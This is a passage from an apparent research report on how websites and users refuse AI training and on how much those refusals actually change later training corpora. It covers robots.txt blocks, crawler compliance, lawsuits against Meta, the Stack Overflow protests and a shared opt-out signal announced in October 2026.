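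The opt-out rate calculated from the Common Crawl list is therefore about a third too low. Lawenda describes this as missing about a third of the opt-outs, but the list misses far more in absolute numbers because it covers only about a quarter of Slovak domains. The percentages imply that about 276 of the 335 opt-outs in the sample, or more than four in five, were on sites missing from the list.

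The list also overstates the role of platforms. Shoptet's default settings opt shops out of training but don't block CCBot, so those shops stay on the list, while sites whose owners block CCBot themselves disappear from it. Defaults produced 71% of opt-outs on the Slovak list but only 30% in the random sample, where individual files made up 47%. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason. Delegated consent is common, but estimates of how common depend heavily on which sites a researcher can see.

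Even the random sample leaves out network-level blocks. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that 17% of Cloudflare sites block AI training, many times the share that Lawenda found using Cloudflare's ready-made file. The two figures cover different sites, but network-level blocks probably account for part of the difference.

### Why publishers say they block

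Large publishers are more likely than small shops to have deliberately decided whether to block AI crawlers, and several have explained their decisions. Many object that AI companies take their articles and send few readers back. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who manages the *Telegraph*'s visibility in search engines, said that publishers block because "there's almost no value exchange". In comments Tobitt reported, he added that AI companies were unwilling to pay for the text they had trained on, and that publishers still needed visits to survive.

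The *New York Times* has made a similar case in court. It blocked GPTBot in August 2023 and sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In its complaint, it gave examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles almost word for word, and argued that AI products were taking away readers and, with them, subscription and advertising income. OpenAI objected to how the newspaper had obtained the examples. The newspaper also believes that AI companies should pay for training on its work, as the Reuters Institute notes. That claim does not depend on what the models produce, so a publisher that wanted payment for any use of its archive might block AI crawlers even if the models never reproduced its articles.

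Other publishers hope that refusing together will give them bargaining power. Anthony Katsur, the head of IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for online advertising, told publishers in January 2026 that "without scarcity, marketplaces won't exist". He suggested that they all block AI bots at once, even if only for 72 hours, to show their strength. According to Tobitt, he also argued that it was never too late to start, because AI companies have to return to news sites for fresh information. This argument depends on new articles rather than those already published.

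Publishers may also block AI crawlers because they worry that a chatbot will attribute false statements to them, according to the Reuters Institute. It notes that others allow the crawlers because they want their journalism to appear in chatbots' answers. At the start of 2026, Fox News, the *Independent* and Politico were among the large sites that allowed all 11 AI crawlers in the count Tobitt reported.

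These statements fit a strategic opt-out, but the timing of the blocks is weaker evidence. News sites began to block GPTBot in large numbers when OpenAI told them how, nine months after ChatGPT became public. In July 2024, 26 reputable news sites went from partly allowing Perplexity's crawler to blocking it completely, a month after press reports that it was ignoring robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues take this as a sign that publishers follow developments in AI closely, but it does not show that they were responding to Perplexity's answers.

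### Refusing training but not search

If lost visits are the main concern, publishers should be more willing to admit crawlers that bring them readers. Under the older arrangement, according to Cloudflare, sites funded by advertising let search engines copy their pages because the search results sent visitors back. Justin Wohl, a former chief revenue officer of the fact-checking site Snopes, argued to Digiday that only the use of content for search offers publishers any possibility of a return.

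Websites refuse AI training more often than they refuse search. According to Rijo, 17% of Cloudflare sites refuse AI training and under 1% refuse search. Among the startups that Mehri and colleagues studied, 3.2% blocked a training crawler and 0.5% blocked an AI search crawler. Every startup that blocked an AI search crawler also blocked at least one training crawler.

News publishers are warier of AI search than other sites are. In the IPTC's count, 38% block GPTBot, 20% block the crawler for ChatGPT's search features, and only 1% block the crawler for Microsoft's Bing. Tobitt reported that among the very largest news sites, 79% blocked a training crawler and 71% blocked at least one crawler that fetches pages for AI answers. A chatbot's summary can replace a visit to a newspaper's site, but it is less likely to replace a visit to the site of a company selling software.

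It is harder for a site to refuse only training when the same crawler collects pages for both search and training, as Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's do. Cloudflare had planned to shut these crawlers out of sites that blocked training, which would have put the sites' place in search results at risk. In September 2026, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* instead introduced a setting that lets the crawlers in but states in robots.txt that they may not use the pages for training. The crawler still copies the page, so the refusal works only if the company then keeps the page out of training. Rijo reported that Microsoft does not expect to support the rule until early 2027.

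### What blocking costs in visits

Publishers who block AI crawlers to protect their readership may lose some of it by doing so. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studied 30 large news sites, 24 of which eventually blocked at least one AI crawler. Because the sites began blocking on different dates, Zhao and Berman could compare sites that had just started with sites that had not yet started or never did.

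The first version of the study, from December 2025, estimated the loss at 23% of all visits and 14% of visits by people. The April 2026 revision uses weekly data from before May 2024, when Google introduced AI summaries in its search results, and estimates a loss of about 7% in the six weeks after blocking. Three separate sources of traffic data produced similar figures. One records the browsing of American households, so the loss probably included visits by people.

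The evidence for a loss is still fairly weak. Only one of the three sources shows a statistically significant loss at the 5% level, and its margin of error runs from about 1% to 13%. Over longer periods, the estimates remain negative but stop being significant after about 20 weeks. Smaller publishers, those ranked 101st to 500th by traffic, show no sign of a loss. Their estimate is slightly positive and could easily be zero.

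Zhao and Berman checked several other explanations. Traffic at the two groups of sites had moved in parallel before the blocks, and a recent fall in visits did not make a site more likely to start blocking. Nineteen of the 24 sites changed nothing else in robots.txt at the time, and the other five made only minor changes. When they assigned the blocks to random dates, the apparent effect mostly disappeared.

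It is less clear why visits would fall so soon. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a publisher less often once it blocks them, so fewer people think of going to its site. Only refusing retrieval could have had this effect within six weeks, but they count a site as blocking from its first rule against any AI crawler. Their study therefore doesn't show how refusing training alone would affect a publisher's visits. Retrieval has also become much more common since the study period, so the effect of refusing it may have changed.

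Zhao and Berman acknowledge that a publisher might accept fewer visits for a while in the hope of better terms later. Some sites in their sample withdrew their blocks in 2024. Other sites make exceptions for companies that pay. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors'. The researchers attribute this to licensing agreements. One company's next training corpus can therefore include articles that another's lacks.

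## How users withdraw posts, conversations and accounts

Most people who supply training data do so through a service someone else runs, by answering questions on a forum, posting photographs on Facebook or typing into a chatbot. The company behind the service decides who may train on that data. To refuse, users have to delete posts, file an objection, change a setting or close an account. Many others have stopped posting because they now ask a chatbot the questions they used to ask other people, rather than to refuse training.

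### The protest at Stack Overflow

In May 2024 Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free, agreed to give OpenAI continuous access to its content through a paid service, partly for training models. Some contributors deleted their answers or replaced them with gibberish, and others changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* attributes the contributors' anger mainly to a lack of consent.

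Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, followed the reaction on the site's discussion pages. The post announcing the deal received 1,065 more downvotes than upvotes. In established users' comments on this and three other AI announcements, almost all reactions about credit or payment were negative. These complaints were about the sale of volunteers' work, so many protesters might have acted the same way however ChatGPT used their answers.

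The protest probably removed little training data. Stack Overflow reversed the edits and suspended some of the users who made them. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) describes a user who lost access for seven days after changing his top-rated answers. Moderators said that posts belonged to a collective work and that users could delete them only in exceptional cases. Scholtz and colleagues found a spike in rollbacks, in which moderators restore an earlier version of a post, but they did not count the protesters. Even a successful deletion would have left older copies, since anyone can download past versions of the site's data from the Internet Archive.

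An earlier protest was closer to a reaction to AI outputs. Stack Overflow had banned AI-generated answers soon after ChatGPT appeared, and its users strongly supported the ban. When the company overturned it in 2023, 125 moderators signed a strike letter, and from June to August strikers stopped closing unsuitable questions and handling complaints. This work helps sort good posts from bad, so withholding it also affects the site's quality as training data.

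### Objecting to Meta's training plans

Meta planned to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked for a Europe-wide legal opinion in September 2024. After the opinion appeared that December, Meta revised its plans and set 27 May 2025 as the start date.

Meta opted in users who did nothing. An official Icelandic notice on Island.is advised people to object before the end of May, because their content might otherwise enter training data from which no one could remove it. The data protection authority in Hamburg, Datenschutz Hamburg, explains that users need not give a reason and that an objection takes effect once Meta confirms it. An objection applies only to future training, so if someone objected in August 2025, Meta could still use their posts for training between 27 May and that date.

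Users may find it hard to check that their objection has worked, even for later training. Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026) reports the Norwegian regulator's view that people can opt out but can hardly be sure their material will stay out of training.

Meta has not published how many users objected. The privacy group noyb, which campaigned against the plan, found in a survey that only 7% of users wanted Meta to train AI on their personal data. The survey also found that 27% had not heard of the plan, and only 39% of Facebook users remembered the email about it. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta telling them, compared with 48% of those over 60. Men were more willing than women to allow the use of their data. The survey measured wishes and awareness, not objections, so it can't show who opted out, but it suggests that many young people's posts remained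 available because they had missed the notice.

In 2026, new commercial terms from Meta would have required news organisations with accounts on its platforms to let it copy and store material from their own websites, including for AI training (Garcia, 2026, *Brazilian court bars Meta AI from using news content without publishers' permission*). An outlet that refused risked losing its place on Facebook and Instagram.

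Norwegian media companies jointly took Meta to court. In Digital Journal's *Norway media take legal action to block Meta from using content* (2026), the head of their association, Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, objects that Meta uses the companies' investments to build AI services that compete with them. Unlike most of the complaints at Stack Overflow, her objection concerns what the AI does. The Oslo District Court ruled for the companies on 28 October, according to MBL's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026). The terms would have applied from 20 November, according to Skipperø's *Oslo tingrett sa nei til Meta* (2026).

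On 3 November a court in São Paulo ordered Meta to stop collecting training material from outlets in three Brazilian media associations. The Straits Times' *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content* (2026) reports that the court also suspended Meta's disputed terms, barred the company from penalising the outlets and set a daily fine of one million reais for non-compliance. Meta suspended the terms within days, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Meta suspende novos termos comerciais após críticas da imprensa global* (2026). The order lets these outlets refuse training without giving up their accounts, but it does not extend the same protection to ordinary users.

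### Chatbot conversations and altered photographs

Since April 2023, OpenAI has let ChatGPT users stop it from training on their new conversations. Anthropic did not normally train its models on consumers' chats with Claude until August 2025, when it asked users to accept new terms that allowed training unless they turned it off. The change covered new and resumed chats. If users later withdrew permission, Anthropic would stop using their stored chats for future training, but the chats would remain part of any model already trained on them.

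Switching off training on private conversations can be more effective than deleting a forum post, because a private conversation usually has no public copies for another crawler to collect. Neither company publishes its opt-out rate, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, lawyers or doctors switch off training more often than students.

People have a more direct reason to respond to an AI output when it alters a photograph of them. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, edit photographs of women so that the women appeared undressed. Objecting to AI training would not have prevented this, because the person making the request supplied the photograph. Taking the picture down could make such requests harder and would also keep it out of later crawls. No reliable count exists of how many people took pictures down.

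### Asking a chatbot instead of a forum

Posting on Stack Overflow had fallen sharply well before the OpenAI deal. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that weekly posts dropped from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, weekly posts had fallen by an average of about 7,000 a year.

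One study compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to replace. Two were Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT, and two were mathematics forums, whose questions it answered poorly at the time. Six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's activity had fallen 25% relative to these sites. The fall was largest for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had plenty of training data. In a 2023 survey, developers who used ChatGPT were also less likely to post on Stack Overflow. These findings suggest that people were getting answers from ChatGPT instead of asking in public. The fall took place by May 2023, so a protest that began in May 2024 cannot explain it.

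In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found no such decline when they compared 26 Reddit communities that offer practical advice, such as legal or technical help, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the margin of error ruled out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts had not increased enough to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

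Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. Different types of community were already diverging at rates as large as the effects that earlier studies attributed to ChatGPT. They point out that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites does not control for anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 25%, but a weaker reason to doubt that substitution occurred, because Stack Overflow lost about as many weekly posts in six months as it had previously lost in three years.

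### What disappears and what remains

Substitution and withdrawal tend to remove different material. A programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot does not post the question on a forum, but the model could already handle that question. If the answer is bad, the programmer can still ask on a forum, where the exchange may help train the next model. People who delete their posts in protest remove whatever knowledge those posts contained, including on questions the model answers badly.

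The questions people still post on Stack Overflow fit this account of substitution. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rate the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions posted between 2020 and 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Topics that were common before ChatGPT lost share to rarer ones, and the fall in basic questions was concentrated in those common topics.

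These are shares of a shrinking total. Suppose there had been 100 Python questions a week, 15 of them advanced. MITSMR Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem* reports that the monthly total of all questions has fallen by about 76% since late 2022. If Python questions fell by 76%, 24 a week would remain. At the new share, about 13 would be advanced and fewer than two would be basic. Advanced questions would make up more than half of the Python questions, even though there would be slightly fewer of them than before.

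Quinn and Gutt (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, found that the drop in questions on StackExchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, came mainly from casual users, who asked about 18% fewer. The questions these users still asked became more complex and more novel, while those of more committed users did not. In an article by Rotterdam School of Management (2025), Gutt suggests that this could improve the data for later models, but warns that public knowledge is lost when questions move to private services.

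More complex questions improve training data only if the answers are also good. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes posts received, and new and expert users cut their posting by similar amounts. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) grouped people by whether they had mostly asked or mostly answered questions before ChatGPT, then tracked them over the following year. Those who had mostly answered wrote fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share of them. Those who had mostly asked wrote more answers, but askers accepted a smaller share, and the answers grew more similar to ones the researchers generated with GPT-3.5. So a new crawl of the site might collect less text from established experts and more written with a chatbot's help.

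Experts may leave because AI makes their contributions less noticeable, which is neither substitution nor a clear refusal. According to Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar*, Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland found that high-reputation users began leaving Stack Overflow faster in 2022. Ching argues that specialists see less point in sharing what they know when anyone can produce an expert-looking answer. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so it cannot have caused departures before then. But if experts do leave for this reason, people may still post hard questions on the forum with nobody there to answer them.

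Basic questions matter too when the subject is new. The stock contains many explanations of a Python loop, but none of a software library that will be released next year. If beginners ask a chatbot about that library, the conversations belong to the chatbot's owner. OpenAI could train models on ChatGPT conversations unless users had switched off training, but a competitor that relied on public web pages could not. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could strengthen the first company to attract many users.

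### Data strikes

In a data strike, users try to turn individual refusals into pressure on a company. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines it as withholding or deleting data to reduce what an organisation has available to train and run its technology. Deletion has limited force if the company keeps a model trained on the deleted material, but regulators can require it to delete the model too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both customers' photographs and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

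The number of people who withdraw their data matters because each extra piece of data usually improves a model by less than the one before. Suppose each doubling of the training data cuts a model's errors by 5%. If half of all contributors withdrew, errors would rise by about 5%. If only 1% withdrew, errors would rise by less than 0.1%, which the company might not notice.

Vincent and colleagues give no minimum number of strikers. Drawing on earlier simulations, they conclude that a small group has little effect on a system with plenty of data, but that a targeted strike can have a disproportionate effect. For example, people who rate films could make recommendations for a single genre worse by withholding their ratings for it. The simulations also showed that a strike almost always harms the strikers' own results most. The same could happen with chatbots if nurses, for example, stopped writing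 publicly about nursing and the answers they rely on got worse.

Contributors who join a strike can lose readers or reputation, which encourages free-riding. If the strike won payment for every contributor, those who had kept posting would be paid too, without that loss. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the strike to others. Developers can also wait it out if they have substitutes, such as older copies, licensed collections or similar material from people who did not join.

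Defacing posts is a form of data poisoning, in which people supply harmful data rather than withhold good data. Vincent and colleagues note that when a company detects and removes such data, the effect is the same as a strike. Defacing posts on Stack Overflow had even less effect than a strike, because moderators restored the original answers. Protesters can also interfere with one another. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that when several groups alter their data to steer the same classifier, each group's success depends on the sizes of the groups and on how well their goals align.

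Organisations that represent many contributors can make coordination easier. The Norwegian and Brazilian media associations sued on behalf of whole industries, so no single newspaper had to give up its Facebook readers and hope that its rivals would do the same. Stack Overflow's contributors were protesting against the company that negotiated with OpenAI, and they had no comparable body to negotiate for them.

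## From a refusal to a change in the corpus

Suppose a newspaper published an article about a new diabetes drug in June 2023 and began refusing Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, in January 2024. By then, CCBot had copied the page, a partner newspaper had reprinted the article, and several health blogs had quoted it. Anyone counting robots.txt files would record a refusal, but a model trained in 2026 could still learn from the article. That depends on what developers do with the older copy, whether other crawlers obey the newspaper's rules, who else has published the text, and whether its contents reappear in another form.

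### Copies made before the block

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) points out that Common Crawl applies a site's refusal only when its crawler, CCBot, visits, so its archive still contains pages from sites that now refuse the crawler. The drug article would be missing from releases made after January 2024 but would remain in those from 2023.

Lee and colleagues found signs of the same problem in CommonPool, a set of image addresses and captions extracted from Common Crawl. For a sample with English captions, they read the robots.txt files of the 50 domains that hosted the most images. About 1.13 million images came from hosts whose files contained rules for crawlers. Of these, about 314,000 (28%) were on hosts that now completely refused CCBot, the crawler that had supplied CommonPool's data.

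The researchers suggest that these sites withdrew their consent after Common Crawl had archived them. That probably explains some cases, but an image is often stored on a different host from the page that displays it. CommonPool's curators needed only the page from Common Crawl, because they downloaded the images themselves. An image host could have refused CCBot from the start, and its images would still have entered the dataset through pages on other sites.

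In either case, the refusal did not remove the addresses, and it may not stop people from downloading the pictures today. Lee and colleagues note that a person downloading CommonPool does not, by default, use the name of an AI crawler. A rule against GPTBot or CCBot therefore does not cover that download. Some hosts also had rules for crawlers in general, but only 3.9% of the images on those hosts were on hosts that refused every crawler.

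Taking a picture down is more effective. In the 12.8-million-image version of CommonPool, about 23% of the pictures were unavailable when researchers tried to download them. Some owners may have removed their pictures, while other links had probably stopped working. A dataset made of links loses material as it ages, whether or not anyone objects to AI. Common Crawl's text archive does not lose material this way because it stores the pages themselves.

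### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

The newspaper's new articles stay out of a crawl only if the crawler obeys its rules. To find out which ones do, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, set up their own websites and observed the crawlers that came. They had a list of 24 names that AI companies use in robots.txt, and got a result for eight:

| Crawler | Company or organisation | Obeyed robots.txt in the test? |
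|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Yes |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | Yes |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No |

Another 13 crawlers, including PerplexityBot, never visited the test sites, so the researchers could not tell whether they would have obeyed the rules. The results can also go out of date. ChatGPT-User obeyed the rules in the test, but OpenAI now warns that those rules may not apply when a user's request prompts the visit.

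The remaining three names, including Google-Extended, do not belong to separate crawlers. A site can refuse Google-Extended to keep its pages out of Google's AI training, but Google's ordinary crawler still copies them for search. The server's records show the visit but not what Google does with the copy. For such names, a test like this one cannot show whether a company has honoured a refusal.

The test also covers only crawlers that identify themselves, and a scraper that poses as an ordinary browser would not appear in the table. So there is good evidence that the declared crawlers of most large American AI companies obeyed robots.txt in 2025, but much less about who else collects refused pages and passes them on.

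Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that most did not trust AI companies to respect robots.txt. However, 59% had never heard of the file, so they had not been in a position to test this. Network-level blocking protected sites better than robots.txt in the researchers' tests, but it still could not prevent training by Google, Meta or the data company Webz.io.

### Copies on other sites

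The newspaper's rules would not cover the partner's reprint even if every crawler obeyed them. To see how much text survives this way, Fan and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl. They removed every site that refused AI crawlers in January 2025. Then they searched both versions of the collection for documents that shared a run of 50 words with pages from three sites.

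| Site the text came from | Documents with a match before filtering | Documents with a match after filtering | Proportion of the original rate that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% | 75% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% | 91% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% | 65% |

The last column slightly overstates how many matching documents were left, because the filtered collection had 8% fewer tokens. If the number of documents also fell by 8%, about 69% of the documents matching the *New York Times* remained, along with 83% of those matching Medical Xpress and 59% of those matching Stack Exchange.

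The matches have different causes. When the researchers read examples, they found that many of the remaining *New York Times* matches came from sites that had republished its text. Medical Xpress was often the republisher, so its refusal removed one copy of a text that was still available elsewhere, perhaps from the original publisher. The Stack Exchange matches were mostly references to other websites, which pages can share without copying each other's answers. The 65% figure therefore does not show that most of Stack Exchange's answers survived.

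Matching on a single run of 50 words is also imprecise. It treats a blog that quotes one long paragraph the same as a site that reprints the full article, and it misses a site that paraphrases the article, although a model could learn the same facts from the paraphrase.

The order in which a developer cleans the data can decide whether a reprint survives, even when the developer honors the same refusals. Suppose the developer first removes duplicates and happens to keep the newspaper's own copy of the drug article. Removing the newspaper's site afterwards would delete the last copy. If the developer removed the site first, the partner's reprint would remain.

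Because filtering leaves copies behind, a developer may also want to limit what a model can recite. *Apertus* describes a Swiss model trained with the Goldfish objective, a method that leaves some tokens out of what the model learns to predict. The paper reports that this strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages that had appeared 128 times in training. The method makes the newspaper's sentences harder to extract, but the model can still learn about the drug.

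### Licences, quotations and summaries

Refused material can also return when its owner licenses it. If the newspaper licensed its archive to one AI company, the drug article would re-enter that company's corpus but remain off limits to others. The newspaper's robots.txt file might still disallow most crawlers, so a survey would continue to count the newspaper as having opted out.

Content from a publisher that has opted out can also reach later models without an agreement. In its 2024 position paper, OpenAI noted that people often quote, review, remix and repost other people's content. Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts, so a health blogger can usually report drug trial results from a newspaper article without the newspaper's permission. If the blog allows crawlers, those results can reach the next model. National news is more likely to reach a model this way than a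 story that only one local newspaper covered.

The article's text may also reach training data through a chatbot. When a user asks about the article, the chatbot can fetch the page and bring its text into the conversation. Liu and colleagues warn that the text could then end up in training if the company trains on its users' conversations, even if it does not use the fetched page directly. They did not measure how often this happens.

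### Applying today's refusals to old crawls

A developer can remove some old copies by applying current robots.txt files to past crawls, as the Apertus team did with the refusals in force in January 2025. The developer would then drop the drug article from the 2023 crawl because the newspaper now refuses crawlers, but would keep the partner's reprint unless the partner had also opted out.

The 8% loss in FineWeb-Edu gives an idea of how much data opt-outs remove. Fan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Apertus, used the same date and approach. They cite earlier estimates of 5% to 7% for three other widely used corpora in April 2024. The higher figure in 2025 is consistent with a rise in opt-outs since then, but the corpora differ, so that rise may not explain the whole increase.

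The 8% applies to English text. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of its data in languages other than English, so its overall loss of data may have been quite different. Refusal rates vary widely between countries, as the counts of German and Czech sites showed. A language whose text comes mainly from a few large publishers could lose much of it if those publishers opted out, even if almost every other site stayed open.

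The loss also depends on which crawlers' blocks a developer counts. Fan and colleagues removed a site if it blocked any of the AI crawlers on their list. Among the 20 domains that lost the most documents, blocks on ByteDance's Bytespider appeared as early as 2021, while blocks on OpenAI's crawler began only in mid-2023. This rule would remove a site that blocked only Bytespider, although the site might have welcomed other developers. Removing only sites that blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, would cut fewer pages, but it would keep pages from publishers who had blocked OpenAI's crawler and overlooked CCBot.

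The 20 domains were mostly news, science and technology, and health sites, but filtering changed the overall mix of subjects and formats only a little. The share of news articles and science and technology pages fell somewhat, while the share of personal blogs rose. This selection effect was small across the whole corpus because the removed sites were a small part of it.

To see what would happen if refusals spread, the researchers removed 1,158 news publishers from the already filtered collection, whether or not they had opted out. This cut the total by about another 4%. News supplies a small share of the tokens in this collection, so it would barely shrink even if almost all of these publishers opted out.

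Retroactive filtering depends on a site's crawler rules on one date. If a site refused crawlers in 2023 but admitted them again before January 2025, its pages would stay in the corpus, including those it published while refusing. If a domain changed hands, the new owner's rules would determine whether the previous owner's pages stayed. The method reflects what a site's operator wants now, which may differ from what the writer wanted when the article came out.

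### The shared signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced plans to support a single robots.txt signal for refusing AI training. Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the proposal. A site adds a group of rules under the name `__usage_ai-training`, as it would for a crawler, with the usual `Disallow` and `Allow` lines. The newspaper could refuse training on all its articles but allow it on a folder of press releases.

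Existing rules do not count as this signal. Sasson (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that even a rule addressed to all crawlers does not apply to the new name. A newspaper that has refused every AI crawler it knows of must still add the new group to use the shared signal. It can keep its old rules, which OpenAI will continue to honour for its own crawlers.

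The companies will not all interpret the signal in the same way. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* applies it to the training of "foundational" generative models. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google it will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages. A publisher therefore cannot use the signal to refuse training at Google and still appear in those answers. The signal will not affect a site's ranking in Google or Bing search results.

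The four companies also have different timetables:

| Company | When it plans to honour the signal |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 |
| Google | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" from October 2026 |
| Anthropic | No date, but work has begun |

Google noted its plans in its crawler documentation on the day of the announcement. None of the companies had implemented the signal by then, so adding it to a site in November 2026 did not yet change what they collected.

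In 2023, Microsoft's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* let sites use two existing page tags, NOCACHE and NOARCHIVE, to limit the use of their pages in Bing Chat and in training. Rijo reports that Microsoft will stop treating these tags as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027. A site that added one in 2023 to refuse training could then become available for training again, even if its owner changed nothing.

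Kelley submitted the signal to the IETF as an individual draft, which anyone can do, and the IETF has not endorsed it or made it an internet standard. The IETF's working group on AI preferences has adopted two other drafts. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines the uses that a site can permit or refuse, and the other draft explains how to put those preferences in robots.txt. Kelley's proposal uses the first draft's definition of AI training but is an alternative to the second draft's way of stating the preference.

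Cooper argues that the proposal may become the usual method whatever the IETF decides, because the largest companies in search and AI have agreed to support it. One of its attractions is that many crawlers can already read the format. Cooper also points out that the proposal has no equivalent for search, although the two companies that dominate web search both support it.

OpenAI states in its announcement that support for the signal is voluntary. The signal records a preference about how a company uses a page but does not prevent the company from copying it. This is a new role for robots.txt, which tells crawlers where they may go. Eight days before the announcement, Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Illyes* on a Google video explaining that robots.txt covers crawling, not the later use of content.

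Because the signal names a purpose, a company could also apply it to pages it obtained from Common Crawl, which would help sites that had blocked the wrong crawler. But the companies have made no clear promise about old copies. Microsoft will honour the new preferences as it crawls, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention pages the company has already collected. The newspaper's signal also would not cover the partner's reprint, because the partner has its own robots.txt file.

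### Why new material is more exposed

Counts of opt-outs can therefore make the loss from the stock look larger than it is. The IPTC found that 41.3% of the news publishers it counted refuse CCBot, but a developer who uses old Common Crawl releases unfiltered still has the pages that CCBot copied before those refusals. Even under the stricter approach that Fan and colleagues tested, the loss was 8% of the tokens, and some of the same text remained on other sites.

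A count of websites can also understate how much text is lost, because the few sites that refuse may include some of the largest suppliers. The effect on the corpus depends on how much usable text the refusing sites supplied and whether the developer has another copy.

Developers have no earlier copies of articles published after an opt-out. Suppose that every newspaper in a group published the same fixed number of articles each year from 2014 through 2026, and that half of the newspapers blocked all crawlers at the start of 2024. A developer who had copied everything until then would still have every article from the first ten years, but only half of those from the last three. Less than 12% of all the articles would be missing, but a model learning about the events of 2025 would have only half the articles from that year.

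Reprints and summaries would replace some of the missing half, as they do for older articles. They help less with new stories, because other sites need time to repeat them and never repeat some of them. A developer who needs the original has to obtain a licence, find another source or ignore the refusal.

If a developer applies current refusals to old crawls, the old material loses largely the same sources as the new. Half the newspapers would then be missing from all thirteen years, including the ten when they allowed every crawler. The same line in a robots.txt file can therefore remove a newspaper's entire archive from this developer's corpus, but only three years of its articles from the corpus of a developer who applies refusals only to new crawls.

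## How selective withdrawal builds up over successive models

A single wave of opt-outs can change the mix of material in a corpus, as when more than half of reputable news sites refused AI crawlers. The change builds up only if each new model gives people further reasons to withdraw. Later waves may add to the first or partly undo its effect, depending on why people opt out.

### One round of withdrawal

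A short formula gives the effect of one round. Let p(x) be the share of the full pool that item x makes up, where an item can be a page, a site or a whole category of sites. Let r(x) be the chance that its owner withdraws it. The item's share of the remaining data, q(x), is then

q(x) = p(x)(1 − r(x)) / Z

where Z is the fraction of the whole pool that remains. Dividing by Z makes the new shares add up to 100%. If r is the same for every item, q equals p. If the rates differ, the change from p to q is the selection effect.

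Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites refused at least one AI crawler. Suppose that sites withdraw at these rates from a pool of 80 reputable sites and 20 misinformation sites. That leaves 32 reputable sites (80 × 0.400) and about 18 misinformation sites (20 × 0.909). The pool shrinks by about half, and the misinformation share rises from 20% to about 36%.

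The 80/20 split is invented, and the example shows close to the largest effect such rates could have. It assumes that a site refusing any one AI crawler is lost to every developer, that every crawler obeys, and that no older or reposted copies survive. If copies preserved half of what each group withdrew, the reputable share would be about 75% instead of 64%. A crawler that ignored robots.txt but called itself ClaudeBot would collect almost the original mix, because about a quarter of the sites in each group blocked requests under that name. The example also counts sites rather than tokens, which could bias it in either direction.

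Applying the same rates again would not give a sound projection, because the 32 reputable sites that stayed are the ones least inclined to refuse. There is no reason to expect another 60% of them to leave next year. Any further shift would need a new cause, such as a new model.

### When withdrawal depends on the previous model

To describe a loop, let the withdrawal rate depend on the model that people have just seen. If M is the current model, the data for the next one follow

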